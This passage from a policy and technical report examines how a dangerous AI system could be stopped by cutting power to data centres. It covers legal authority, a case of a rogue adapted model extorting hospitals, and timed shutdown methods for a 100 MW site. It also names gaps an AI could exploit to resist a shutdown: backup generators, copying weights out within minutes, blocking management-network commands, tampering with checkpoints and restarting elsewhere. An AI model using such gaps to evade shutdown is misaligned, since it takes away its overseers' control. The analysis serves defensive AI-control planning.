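| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on computers the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the building | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
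| 5 | Compel others to disconnect it from the network | Internet carriers and exchanges, building operator | There are many of them, and one missed connection is enough |
| 6 | Disconnect the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power, or computers outside US jurisdiction |

An EPO button belongs to the fourth step, because the data centre's operator controls it. The most effective way of cutting the power therefore comes two steps before the least effective, which is cutting off the utility supply. Officials turn to the utility only when they can't get the operator to act, and by then they can't control the operator's generators either.

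Colgan and colleagues consider a moderately dangerous system on hardware that someone can identify, rather than a threat to civilisation, since people might quickly set legal obstacles aside in such an emergency. In their example, the mid-sized firm in the colocation data centre has adapted a licensed model for commercial cyber operations. Over several weeks the system gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins to extract payments from them.

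The mid-sized firm in this case probably doesn't earn $500 million a year from one AI system, so the American bill wouldn't cover it unless the department changed the definition. The developer of the original model might well be large enough to be covered, but it couldn't stop the adapted copy. The owner of the building could stop the copy, but the bill doesn't cover the owner. The British amendment would apply directly to the owner if the building were in Britain.

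The paper identifies five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including the difficulty of finding where the system is running, the backup power that kept data centres going in Northern Virginia, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Not knowing the location can make the other problems irrelevant, because nobody can open the right breaker without knowing which building the system is in. Running a model takes far less computing than training one, so a system could be in a smaller and less visible building than the one where it was trained.

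### Could US officials cut the power lawfully?

Colgan and colleagues claim that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to such a system quickly. They write that if private firms didn't act voluntarily, the realistic route would be through the courts.

Lieu describes an apparent counterexample. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department got Anthropic's two most powerful AI models taken offline by issuing a directive under its export-control powers, which govern the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. The government had concluded that the models' safeguards could not prevent catastrophic cyber incidents.

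This shows that a federal agency can stop a model without a kill-switch law, at least when the company complies. It is evidence about the third step on the ladder, because Anthropic controlled its models and nobody had to cut the power. An export directive would have been much less useful against a system whose operator refused to obey or couldn't be found.

The electricity laws offer less authority to order a shutdown. Outside a shortage, the closest provision is Section 215A of the Federal Power Act. If the President identifies a grid security emergency, such as a cyberattack, the Energy Secretary can issue orders without notice to protect the grid. An AI system attacking power stations might count as such an emergency. The one in the Brown example, which extracts payments from hospitals and other organisations, probably would not unless its access to utilities threatened the grid.

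The rules usually let utilities disconnect a customer at once if the customer's equipment is dangerous. But these rules are about fire and electric shock, and a utility that stretched them to cover software could be sued by every tenant in the building.

The courts may act faster than the paper suggests. A federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, without first hearing the other side, if waiting would cause irreparable harm. A case like the Brown example would also involve evidence of crimes, so agents could seek a search warrant, which a judge can approve by telephone. FBI agents have long used warrants to take servers out of data centres. Unplugging the right servers would cut the power downstream of the generators and the central UPS, so only a rack battery could keep the servers running.

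No American official has a clear power to have a utility disconnect a data centre because of what an AI system is doing. Officials may still be able to stop identified hardware quickly by other lawful means, such as a search warrant. But a warrant requires evidence of a crime and a particular place to search. Investigators may have neither until the system has already done harm, and a warrant for a few servers wouldn't cover a system spread across several halls.

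### Matching the measure to the incident

An order to cut power to a whole building is a crude response to most AI incidents. Feldgoise and colleagues at CSET describe levels at which someone could intervene, from chips and buildings to software and network connections. Each level allows both narrow and broad measures. For example, an operator could block a single network address or cut many connections, and could disconnect a single chip or everything in the building.

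The right measure depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company can block only that user. If an agent has escaped from a contained environment without its operator's knowledge, several broader measures may be necessary at once, and more people have to coordinate them. CSET suggests that whoever issues the order should first establish where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked.

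The site's records could include much of the information needed for a power cut, such as which breakers feed which racks, whether there are batteries downstream of those breakers, and who is on duty. It is harder to find out which racks the AI system is using, because software moves work between machines. Without that information, an official might have to choose between a narrow cut that misses part of the system and a broad one that stops unrelated work.

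Power readings alone aren't enough to answer the last of CSET's questions, because they may miss backup power and can stay high after the work has stopped. The American bill would let the department verify compliance through the company's operating records, an audit or an on-site inspection. Using more than one of these would be safer.

### Objections to a shutdown power

The most obvious drawback of a shutdown order is the harm to others who depend on the same computers. In a colocation building, a hospital's records might run in the cage next to the dangerous system. Hospitals, banks and utilities may also rely on a widely used AI model, so stopping it could do some of the damage the order was meant to prevent.

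Supporters reply that a shutdown authority planned in advance would allow smaller steps. Lieu objects that, with the June directive, the government had no option between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world". His bill would require the department to weigh the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, and to consider slowing a system or moving essential users to a substitute before shutting it down. Those steps would work through software. Neither proposal sets out similar steps for cutting electricity, although EPO zones, or OVH's plan for remote cut-offs in separate parts of a site, could provide them.

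A government could also abuse the power, for example to punish a company that had criticised it or to silence a service before an election. Both proposals have safeguards. The British minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. Under Sobel's version, the High Court could cancel measures that officials had taken on the premises and order compensation. In the United States, the Secretary would have to report to Congress, and the company could go to court.

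The American safeguards would be slow, however. A request for reconsideration goes back to the Secretary who gave the order, and counts as refused if the Secretary does not reply within five days. The order stays in force throughout, and the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. This is sensible if the system is dangerous, but a mistaken or abusive order might keep the company offline for weeks. Orders that expired automatically, and could be renewed only if the government showed that the danger remained, would do less damage.

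A shutdown system could also give attackers a new target. A hacker or hostile state that gained control of a switch for many data centres could turn them all off at once. This would interrupt their services and could endanger the grid, because thousands of megawatts of demand would disappear together, as happened in Virginia in July 2026.

Under both proposals, an official would send an order to people at the company or the data centre, who would carry it out. Neither proposal requires a remote switch in a government office. An attacker could still forge an order, which is presumably one reason the British amendment requires secure channels. Staff could call a known number to confirm the order before acting, which would delay the shutdown by perhaps a few minutes. A hard-wired EPO button needs no network connection, so an attacker could misuse it only by getting into the room or persuading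 someone already there.

Some opponents consider new powers unnecessary because governments already have tools that work. Lieu answers that the June episode proves the need for new powers, since Washington had to improvise with a trade rule not designed for AI emergencies. In *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, MacKenzie says the campaign group ARI supports the bill as a commonsense safeguard. The June episode partly supports both sides, because the tool worked but a company that wanted to resist might have had good grounds to challenge it in court.

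### Copies at other sites

Cutting the power stops the chips in one building, but any copies of the same system running elsewhere continue. Such copies can exist without any attempt to escape, because companies run a popular model in several regions so that it answers quickly and stays available if one site fails. They also license models to customers, who run them on their own computers. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and no company or government can then recall every copy.

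Having to stop many sites also makes success less likely. Suppose each site has a 95% chance of going off on time, and the outcomes are independent. The chance that all of them do is

0.95^10 ≈ 60% for ten sites, and

0.95^50 ≈ 8% for fifty.

The whole system stops only when the slowest site does. Nine data centres might stop within a minute, but if the tenth has generators and an operator who doesn't answer the telephone, the system could keep running for days. The outcomes at different sites wouldn't be independent. Sites with the same owner might all respond well because they had practised the same procedure, or all fail because of the same fault.

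If the developer controls all the copies and its software still works, a command from the developer is much better than a series of power cuts. Cutting the power is more useful when commands have failed and the system is running at a few known sites. A very large training run may come close to being confined to a few sites, because it needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them. However, even one job can span more than one state, as Microsoft's linked campuses show.

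Data centres in other countries would be even harder to shut down. An American order to a utility has no force in Ireland or the UAE, and the British amendment would work only at data centres that British officials could enter or whose owners would obey. Governments could agree in advance to act on one another's requests, but at least two sets of officials would have to handle each request before anyone opened a breaker.

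Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to systems that could not quickly restart elsewhere. They consider a power cut unlikely to work against a system that could restart elsewhere faster than people could detect it and issue an order. In a paper for RAND in November 2025, Vermeer examined the extreme case of an AI system that is out of control and already running around the world. He concluded that existing technical tools were unlikely to stop it reliably, and that countries acting alone and at short notice would probably fail. He recommended that countries plan together before a crisis, and gave most emphasis to preventing such a spread.

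## Stopping one 100-megawatt site in four ways: a worked timeline

Suppose an official has the authority to stop an AI system, knows which building it is in, and reaches staff who will obey. How long the chips keep computing then depends on the method the staff use and how well they have prepared.

### The model site

The site is the 100 MW one from earlier sections, with more of its details filled in. These are assumptions, chosen to be plausible:

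- The computers draw 80 MW, and the cooling and other equipment 20 MW.
- Eight halls contain 570 GB300 racks. Each rack has 18 compute trays (the servers) with four GPUs apiece, which makes 10,260 trays and 41,040 GPUs.
- The rack batteries last between 90 seconds and four minutes at full load.
- The central UPS units last between one and five minutes. Introl's *UPS and Battery Systems* gives one to two minutes as usual for the largest internet companies and five for colocation.
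- The standby generators take over within a minute and have fuel for 48 hours.
- The coolant pumps run on UPS power, while the chillers have to wait for the generators.
- Each hall has an EPO button that opens the UPS outputs. It may or may not switch off the rack batteries.
- The chips work at full load until they stop.

The times below are measured from when the order reaches the staff on duty, or the utility if the utility has to act. The example site has both a full set of rack batteries and a central UPS, to show the delay each one adds, though few owners would pay for both. The 80 MW for computers may also be high. According to NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency*, which promotes the company's own power-saving software, losses can leave only about 60% of a site's electricity for useful AI work. A site like that would have fewer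 racks, but the times would hardly change.

### An orderly stop through the scheduler

Many AI clusters use a scheduler called Slurm to assign jobs to servers. Before cancelling a training run, an operator would normally have it save a checkpoint. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) studied 55 days of training on a 504-GPU cluster and estimated that each save took 18 to 32 seconds. A model that needed 41,040 GPUs would have much more to save, so the site would need far faster storage to match those times.

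Slurm then signals every process to finish. If a process hasn't ended after a set time, 30 seconds by default, Slurm sends a second signal that the process can't ignore. Even this sometimes fails, usually because the process is waiting for a network file system. In a log that SchedMD, Slurm's developer, analysed in *Job not ending with signals*, Slurm stopped trying a minute after the second signal. SchedMD assumed that Slurm had then taken the server out of use. Some users allow longer, and wkudo (2025), in *How to update UnkillableStepTimeout?*, asked how to raise the limit to around 120 seconds.

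In the best case, the operator takes ten seconds to enter the command, the current training step ends within six, the save takes 18, and the processes finish a few seconds later. The jobs end after about 40 seconds. In the worst case, the operator needs a minute, the save takes 32 seconds, and a stuck process uses up both waiting periods, so the jobs end after just over four minutes. The GPUs are then idle but still have power. Shutting down the servers cleanly might take another one to five minutes.

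An orderly stop can also disable the software carrying it out. Meta (2026) encountered this problem while preparing to cut the power to whole groups of data centres as a test. The shutdown signals also stopped the controllers sending them, so some services never received the signal and kept running. Meta solved this by letting the controllers ignore shutdown signals related to power.

### Power-off over the management network

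Each server contains a small second computer, called a baseboard management controller, that runs on standby power and usually has its own network connection. It can switch the server on or off whatever the main processors are doing. NVIDIA's *Redfish Commands for Compute Tray* lists two ways to switch off. "GracefulShutdown" lets the operating system close its programs first, and "ForceOff" cuts the power at once. "ForceOff" suits an emergency better because it doesn't depend on the operating system, which an AI system might control.

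The switch is inside the tray, downstream of the busbar and everything connected to it, so the rack battery stays charged but can't power the GPUs.

The operator has to send 10,260 commands, one for each tray. A prepared script that handled 1,000 trays at a time, at one second per command, would finish in about 11 seconds, or roughly 20 seconds including the time to start it. If the script handled only 100 trays at a time and each command took five seconds, the job would take almost nine minutes, plus a minute to log in. Some controllers would probably not respond. If 0.5% failed, staff would have to find 51 trays and pull them out by hand, which might take five people another ten minutes.

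Operators of these racks may have an automatic system for cutting a rack's power when water leaks. When NVIDIA's Mission Control software detects a leak in a GB300 rack, it immediately switches off the output of the power shelves and alerts the building's control system, which opens the rack's breakers and then closes its coolant valves. If a leak affects a whole row, the building's system opens the breakers of every rack in it. An operator could adapt this to stop an AI system, although NVIDIA's instructions don't mention rack batteries, which might start to discharge when the shelves switch off.

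The management network's security depends on its passwords. NVIDIA's examples use the default user name and password, with a warning to replace them. An intruder or an AI system that obtained the site's actual login details could block the command or switch the trays back on afterwards. The scheduler is more exposed to this weakness because it is on the network that the jobs use.

### The buttons and the utility

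If someone is standing at the EPO button in each hall when the order comes over the radio, all eight halls can lose power in about five seconds. A single control that operated all eight buttons would do the same. One person walking from hall to hall, at two minutes per hall, would take 16 minutes. If the buttons didn't cover the rack batteries, the last hall could run for up to four more minutes.

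A training run spread across all eight halls would stall as soon as the first hall lost power. If the halls were running a model for users instead, each would keep working until someone reached it and cut its power.

If the utility cuts the power and nobody else acts, the site keeps running on diesel for 48 hours with full tanks, 24 hours with half-full tanks, or indefinitely if tankers keep delivering fuel.

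| Method | Fastest | Slowest | Longest step, fastest case | Longest step, slowest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly stop, until the jobs end | 40 seconds | 4 minutes | Saving the checkpoint | Waiting for stuck processes |
| Orderly stop, until the servers are off | 1 minute 40 seconds | 9 minutes | Shutting down the servers | Shutting down the servers |
| Forced power-off over the management network | 20 seconds | 20 minutes | Sending the commands | Pulling out trays that don't respond |
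| EPO in every hall | 5 seconds | 20 minutes | Passing on the order and pressing | Walking between halls |
| Grid disconnection alone | 24 hours | No limit | Using up half-full tanks | Fuel deliveries |

The EPO is the fastest method if the staff are ready, but it is no faster than the management network if one person has to do everything. Staff could use both at once. A network fault or a broken shunt trip would disable only one of them, since the network turns off each tray through the tray's own switch and not through the shunt trip.

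Disconnecting the grid has very different results at other sites, or if someone disables the generators first. The times below are based on the utility taking ten seconds to cut the power if it has a remotely controlled breaker ready, and 58 minutes if it has to work out what to do, as in Strasbourg.

| Site, after grid disconnection | Fastest | Slowest | Longest step, fastest case | Longest step, slowest case |
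|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model site with its generators already disabled | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 1 hour 7 minutes | Draining the batteries | Finding and opening the right breaker |
| Site with no backup | 10 seconds | 58 minutes | Opening the breaker | Finding and opening the right breaker |
| Site with its own gas-fired plant and the same batteries | 2 minutes 40 seconds | No limit | Draining the batteries, if the plant trips | Gas supply |

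A site with no backup can therefore take longer to stop than one with batteries, if only the second site's utility has prepared.

### How much computing fits into the delay

*Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest training tests with published speeds. The model has two trillion parameters and uses 130 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). It was trained on 12,288 GB300 GPUs, less than a third of the number at the model site. Each training step used 12,288 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 101 million tokens.

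The paper doesn't give the length of a step, but training takes roughly six calculations per token for each parameter in use. One step therefore needs

6 × 130 billion × 101 million ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁹ calculations.

The GPUs together performed 1.3 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second, so a step took about six seconds. *Checkmate* (2025) uses a similar figure, 4.58 seconds, for a run like the one that produced Meta's Llama 3 405B.

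NVIDIA reported in April 2026 that four GB300 racks running DeepSeek-R1 produced 1,555,110 tokens a second in a test that simulates a busy service. At that rate, 570 racks answering users would produce about 222 million tokens a second. The last column of the table shows a single AI agent writing at an illustrative speed of 100 tokens a second.

| Time | Training steps | Tokens from the whole site | Tokens from one agent |
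|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 5 | 6.6 billion | 3,000 |
| 5 minutes | 50 | 66 billion | 30,000 |
| 48 hours | 28,800 | 38 trillion | 17 million |

The site totals are rough. A larger model would produce fewer tokens, and real demand is rarely as steady as in a benchmark. Newer hardware would produce more. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that a Vera Rubin rack reached up to 3.7 times the output of a GB300 rack in tests published in September.

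Five more steps would hardly change a model trained over many thousands. In 48 hours, however, the run in the example would process 2.9 trillion tokens. Fan and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 31.6 billion parameters, on about one trillion tokens in total.

For an agent that is already doing harm, even 30 seconds may matter. It could send dozens of short commands in 3,000 tokens, and thousands of agents could be doing the same at once. A few minutes might also be enough to copy the model out of the building. At one byte per parameter, two trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes, and a connection of 100 gigabits a second could carry them in

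16 trillion bits ÷ 100 billion bits per second = 160 seconds.

Limits on outgoing traffic would slow this down at most sites, but anyone choosing a stop that takes minutes should first disconnect the site from outside networks.

### Lost work

A sudden power cut destroys whatever a training run has done since its last checkpoint. On Lablup's cluster, the run normally saved a checkpoint every 2.23 hours, and 23 unplanned stops lost an average of 0.98 hours of work each. If one job used all 41,040 GPUs at the model site, the same loss would be about 40,000 GPU-hours, or $120,000 at an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour.

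A site this large would probably save more often, because its hardware would fail more often. The usual rule for choosing the interval balances the time spent saving against the work lost in failures:

best interval = √(2 × time per save × average time between failures).

For Lablup, with 18 seconds per save and 56.2 hours between failures, this gives a best interval of 45 minutes, about a third of the interval it was using. *Checkmate* cites a failure rate from Meta's Llama 3 training of 2 per 100,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a job using the whole model site would fail about every 73 minutes. If a save took 30 seconds, the best interval would be about eight and a half minutes, and a sudden cut would destroy a little over four minutes of work on average, worth about $9,000.

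Owners of large clusters already deal with frequent sudden stops. *FFTrainer* (2025) estimates that GPU failures alone give a cluster with tens of thousands of GPUs a 91% chance of breaking down within three hours. *Checkmate* describes a way to save training progress much more often by copying the training updates over the network to other machines. A power cut to the whole site would also destroy that copy if those machines were in the same building and held it only in memory.

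Restarting takes time whichever method the staff used. Lablup's cluster needed an average of 33 minutes to load its data and checkpoint. *FFTrainer* reports that just setting up the connections among 2,048 GPUs can take up to 1,000 seconds. A model that is answering users has no training progress to lose, so a power cut only interrupts the answers in progress and keeps the model offline until it restarts.

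### Hot chips and stopped pumps

*Generative Design for Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling for Data Centers* (2026) gives 1,200 watts as the maximum heat output of one GPU in the GB200, the model before the GB300. Coolant carries the heat away through narrow channels in a cold plate, a metal block that sits on the chip. In Lenovo's version of the GB300 rack, liquid removes 118 kW and air removes 18 kW.

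If the pumps stop while the chips are working, only the metal and the little coolant in the plate can absorb the heat. Suppose they need 800 joules to warm by one degree. The temperature then rises by

1,200 watts ÷ 800 joules per degree = 1.5 °C a second.

A chip with 30 degrees to spare would reach its limit in 20 seconds. It would then slow down and, if that weren't enough, switch itself off.

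A chip that loses power stops producing heat immediately. The small amount of heat left in it spreads into the cold plate, so stopping the chips and pumps together should do little harm. The risk comes from stopping the pumps while the chips are still running, so NVIDIA's leak procedure opens the breakers before it closes the coolant valves.

If an EPO button doesn't switch off the rack batteries, the equipment stops in the wrong order. The pumps stop because they have no other supply, but the batteries keep the chips running. The chips would then probably overheat and shut down well before the four minutes given in the table. This would shorten the halt time, but it relies on the chips' own protection working in thousands of trays at once. Having the EPO switch off the batteries as well would be safer.

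There seem to be no published measurements of how a GB300 rack behaves when its pumps fail at full load. *Generative Design for Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling for Data Centers* models only steady operation. The 20-second figure above depends on an assumed cold plate.

### Disks and failures on restart

Storage drives often hold new data in a temporary cache before writing it permanently, and a sudden power cut can erase the cache. If the cut comes during a save, the unfinished checkpoint may be unusable, though the one before it should be intact. Google puts batteries in its server racks partly so that the servers can shut down cleanly, which protects users' data and speeds up the restart.

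Software can provide much of the same protection. Meta's *Power Loss Siren* (2021) explains that the company's file system emptied the disk cache after every permanent write, so a power failure couldn't destroy data already confirmed as saved. This slowed writing. Meta was considering whether to write less often and rely on the warning from its rack batteries instead, which would make a power cut without warning more dangerous.

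The best evidence on sudden cuts comes from Meta's tests in 2026. After practising on new and small sites, its engineers switched off large groups of data centres that were running storage, AI and other important work, without preparing them first. They had decided beforehand to tolerate brief errors and a limited number of failed racks, but not the loss of stored data or permanent damage to the buildings' equipment. Meta describes the tests as successful but doesn't publish how many racks failed. Its servers have rack batteries, so many of them probably had about 45 seconds between the warning and the loss of power to save their data. An EPO that switched off the batteries would give them no time to do this.

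Restarting was also difficult because some of the services that start other services depended on one another, so none of them could start first. Meta now looks for these loops before it installs new software, and has a recovery kit for any it misses. Other owners may discover such loops only after an emergency.

Some hardware that worked before the power cut will fail to restart. An orderly shutdown prevents only some of these failures, because the equipment still cools down and warms up again.

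### Is a short controlled stop worth it?

An orderly stop saves between $9,000 and $120,000 worth of training work in these examples. Preventing hardware damage could save much more. If a sudden cut ruined ten more trays than an orderly stop would have, at an assumed $200,000 each, the extra damage would be $2 million.

The American bill in the previous section treats $100 million of damage as one threshold for an emergency. Waiting to save $120,000 of work would be a bad bargain if the delay raised the chance of such damage by more than

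$120,000 ÷ $100 million = 0.12%,

or about one in 800. With the $2 million of hardware included, the figure rises to about 2%. If an AI system is attacking hospitals or has taken over the cluster's software, the risk from waiting is probably higher than that, and staff should cut the power at once. If someone has found a worrying test result in a training run with no outside connections, waiting 40 seconds is probably cheaper.

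A controlled stop also gives the servers time to save the records in their memory. But a system that controls the servers could use the same seconds to delete those records or tamper with the checkpoint, so staff should keep the older checkpoints as well.

The wait needs a limit that the cluster's software can't extend. One option, from the earlier comparison with factory machines, is a separate timer that opens the breakers whether or not the work has finished. Rack batteries could do a similar job. Meta's lasted 90 seconds, and the servers had at least 45 seconds' warning before the batteries ran out, which is longer than the 18 to 32 seconds Lablup's cluster needed for a save. If staff started a save and opened the UPS outputs at the same moment, the batteries would power the chips during the save and then run out.

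This would work only if the pumps, network switches and storage servers also had power for those 90 seconds.

### Keeping the site off

Many parts of a data centre can restart automatically, so staff have to deal with each of them after the chips have stopped.

| What could restart the site | How to prevent it |
|---|---|
| The grid supply | Padlock the open breakers |
| The standby generators | Set their controls to off, and close the fuel valves or disconnect the starter batteries |
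| The UPS units | Turn off automatic restart and open the battery breakers |
| The servers | Set them to stay off when power returns |
| The job software | Turn off automatic retries and empty the queue |
| Someone with remote access | Disconnect the management network and change the passwords |

Electricians lock a breaker open and label it so that nobody else restores the power by mistake while they work, a practice called "lockout-tagout". HPE's *Power Off Compute Cabinets*, a guide to switching off the company's supercomputers, requires it before maintenance. To keep an AI system off, someone other than the owner would have to hold the keys, because the owner has a reason to restart it.

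NVIDIA's trays have a setting for what happens when power returns: stay off, switch on, or go back to the previous state. With the third option, a tray that staff had switched off by command would stay off, but one that was running when someone pressed the EPO button would restart, because its previous state was "on". To prevent this, staff would have to either change the setting on all 10,260 trays before the cut, since the management controllers lose power too, or keep the breakers open until they could isolate the trays.

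Trays switched off over the management network are easier to restart than trays cut off by opening the breakers. NVIDIA warns that a server's power button leaves standby power on while the machine is plugged in. In NVIDIA's *Rack Reboot Sequence*, staff switch the trays on through the same controllers that can switch them off, so one script could restart the whole site.

Recovery software can undo an orderly stop in minutes. On Lablup's cluster, the software usually tried to restart a failed job after 11 minutes, and in a third of cases its repeated attempts eventually succeeded. NVIDIA advertises an "autonomous recovery engine" that isolates a fault and quickly restarts the job. If such a system treated a deliberate stop as a failure, it might restart the run while officials were still discussing what to do next.

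Someone outside the company may want proof that the site is still off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests measuring the power the site draws, accounting for any on-site generation, and possibly using thermal cameras. Heat is useful evidence because computers drawing 80 MW give off 80 MW of heat wherever their electricity comes from. A few running racks would be much harder to detect this way, so inspectors would also need to enter the halls.

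### The model is still there

None of the four methods deletes the model. Lablup detected 523 checkpoints of about 1.3 terabytes each in 55 days, and storage use on its cluster grew by about 510 terabytes. A power cut would have left nearly all of that data intact. Anyone who removed the drives could read it elsewhere unless the owner had encrypted it and kept the keys separately.

Whoever restarted the model wouldn't need the same site, either. The software that Fan and colleagues describe can load a checkpoint onto a different arrangement of GPUs from the one that saved it. Continuing the training at full speed would still take thousands of chips, but running the finished model takes far fewer. Each GB300 GPU has about 298 gigabytes of memory, so the 2-terabyte model would fit on

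2,000 ÷ 298 ≈ 7 GPUs,

with a little room to spare. Two of the site's 10,260 trays have eight.

To keep the model from running again, officials would have to secure the storage as well as the breakers, and find any copies already sent off-site. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers it fairly straightforward to shut down AI systems confined to data centres, but doubts whether anyone could shut down one that had spread widely to personal computers. A two-terabyte model is too large for most personal computers, but a smaller one might fit.
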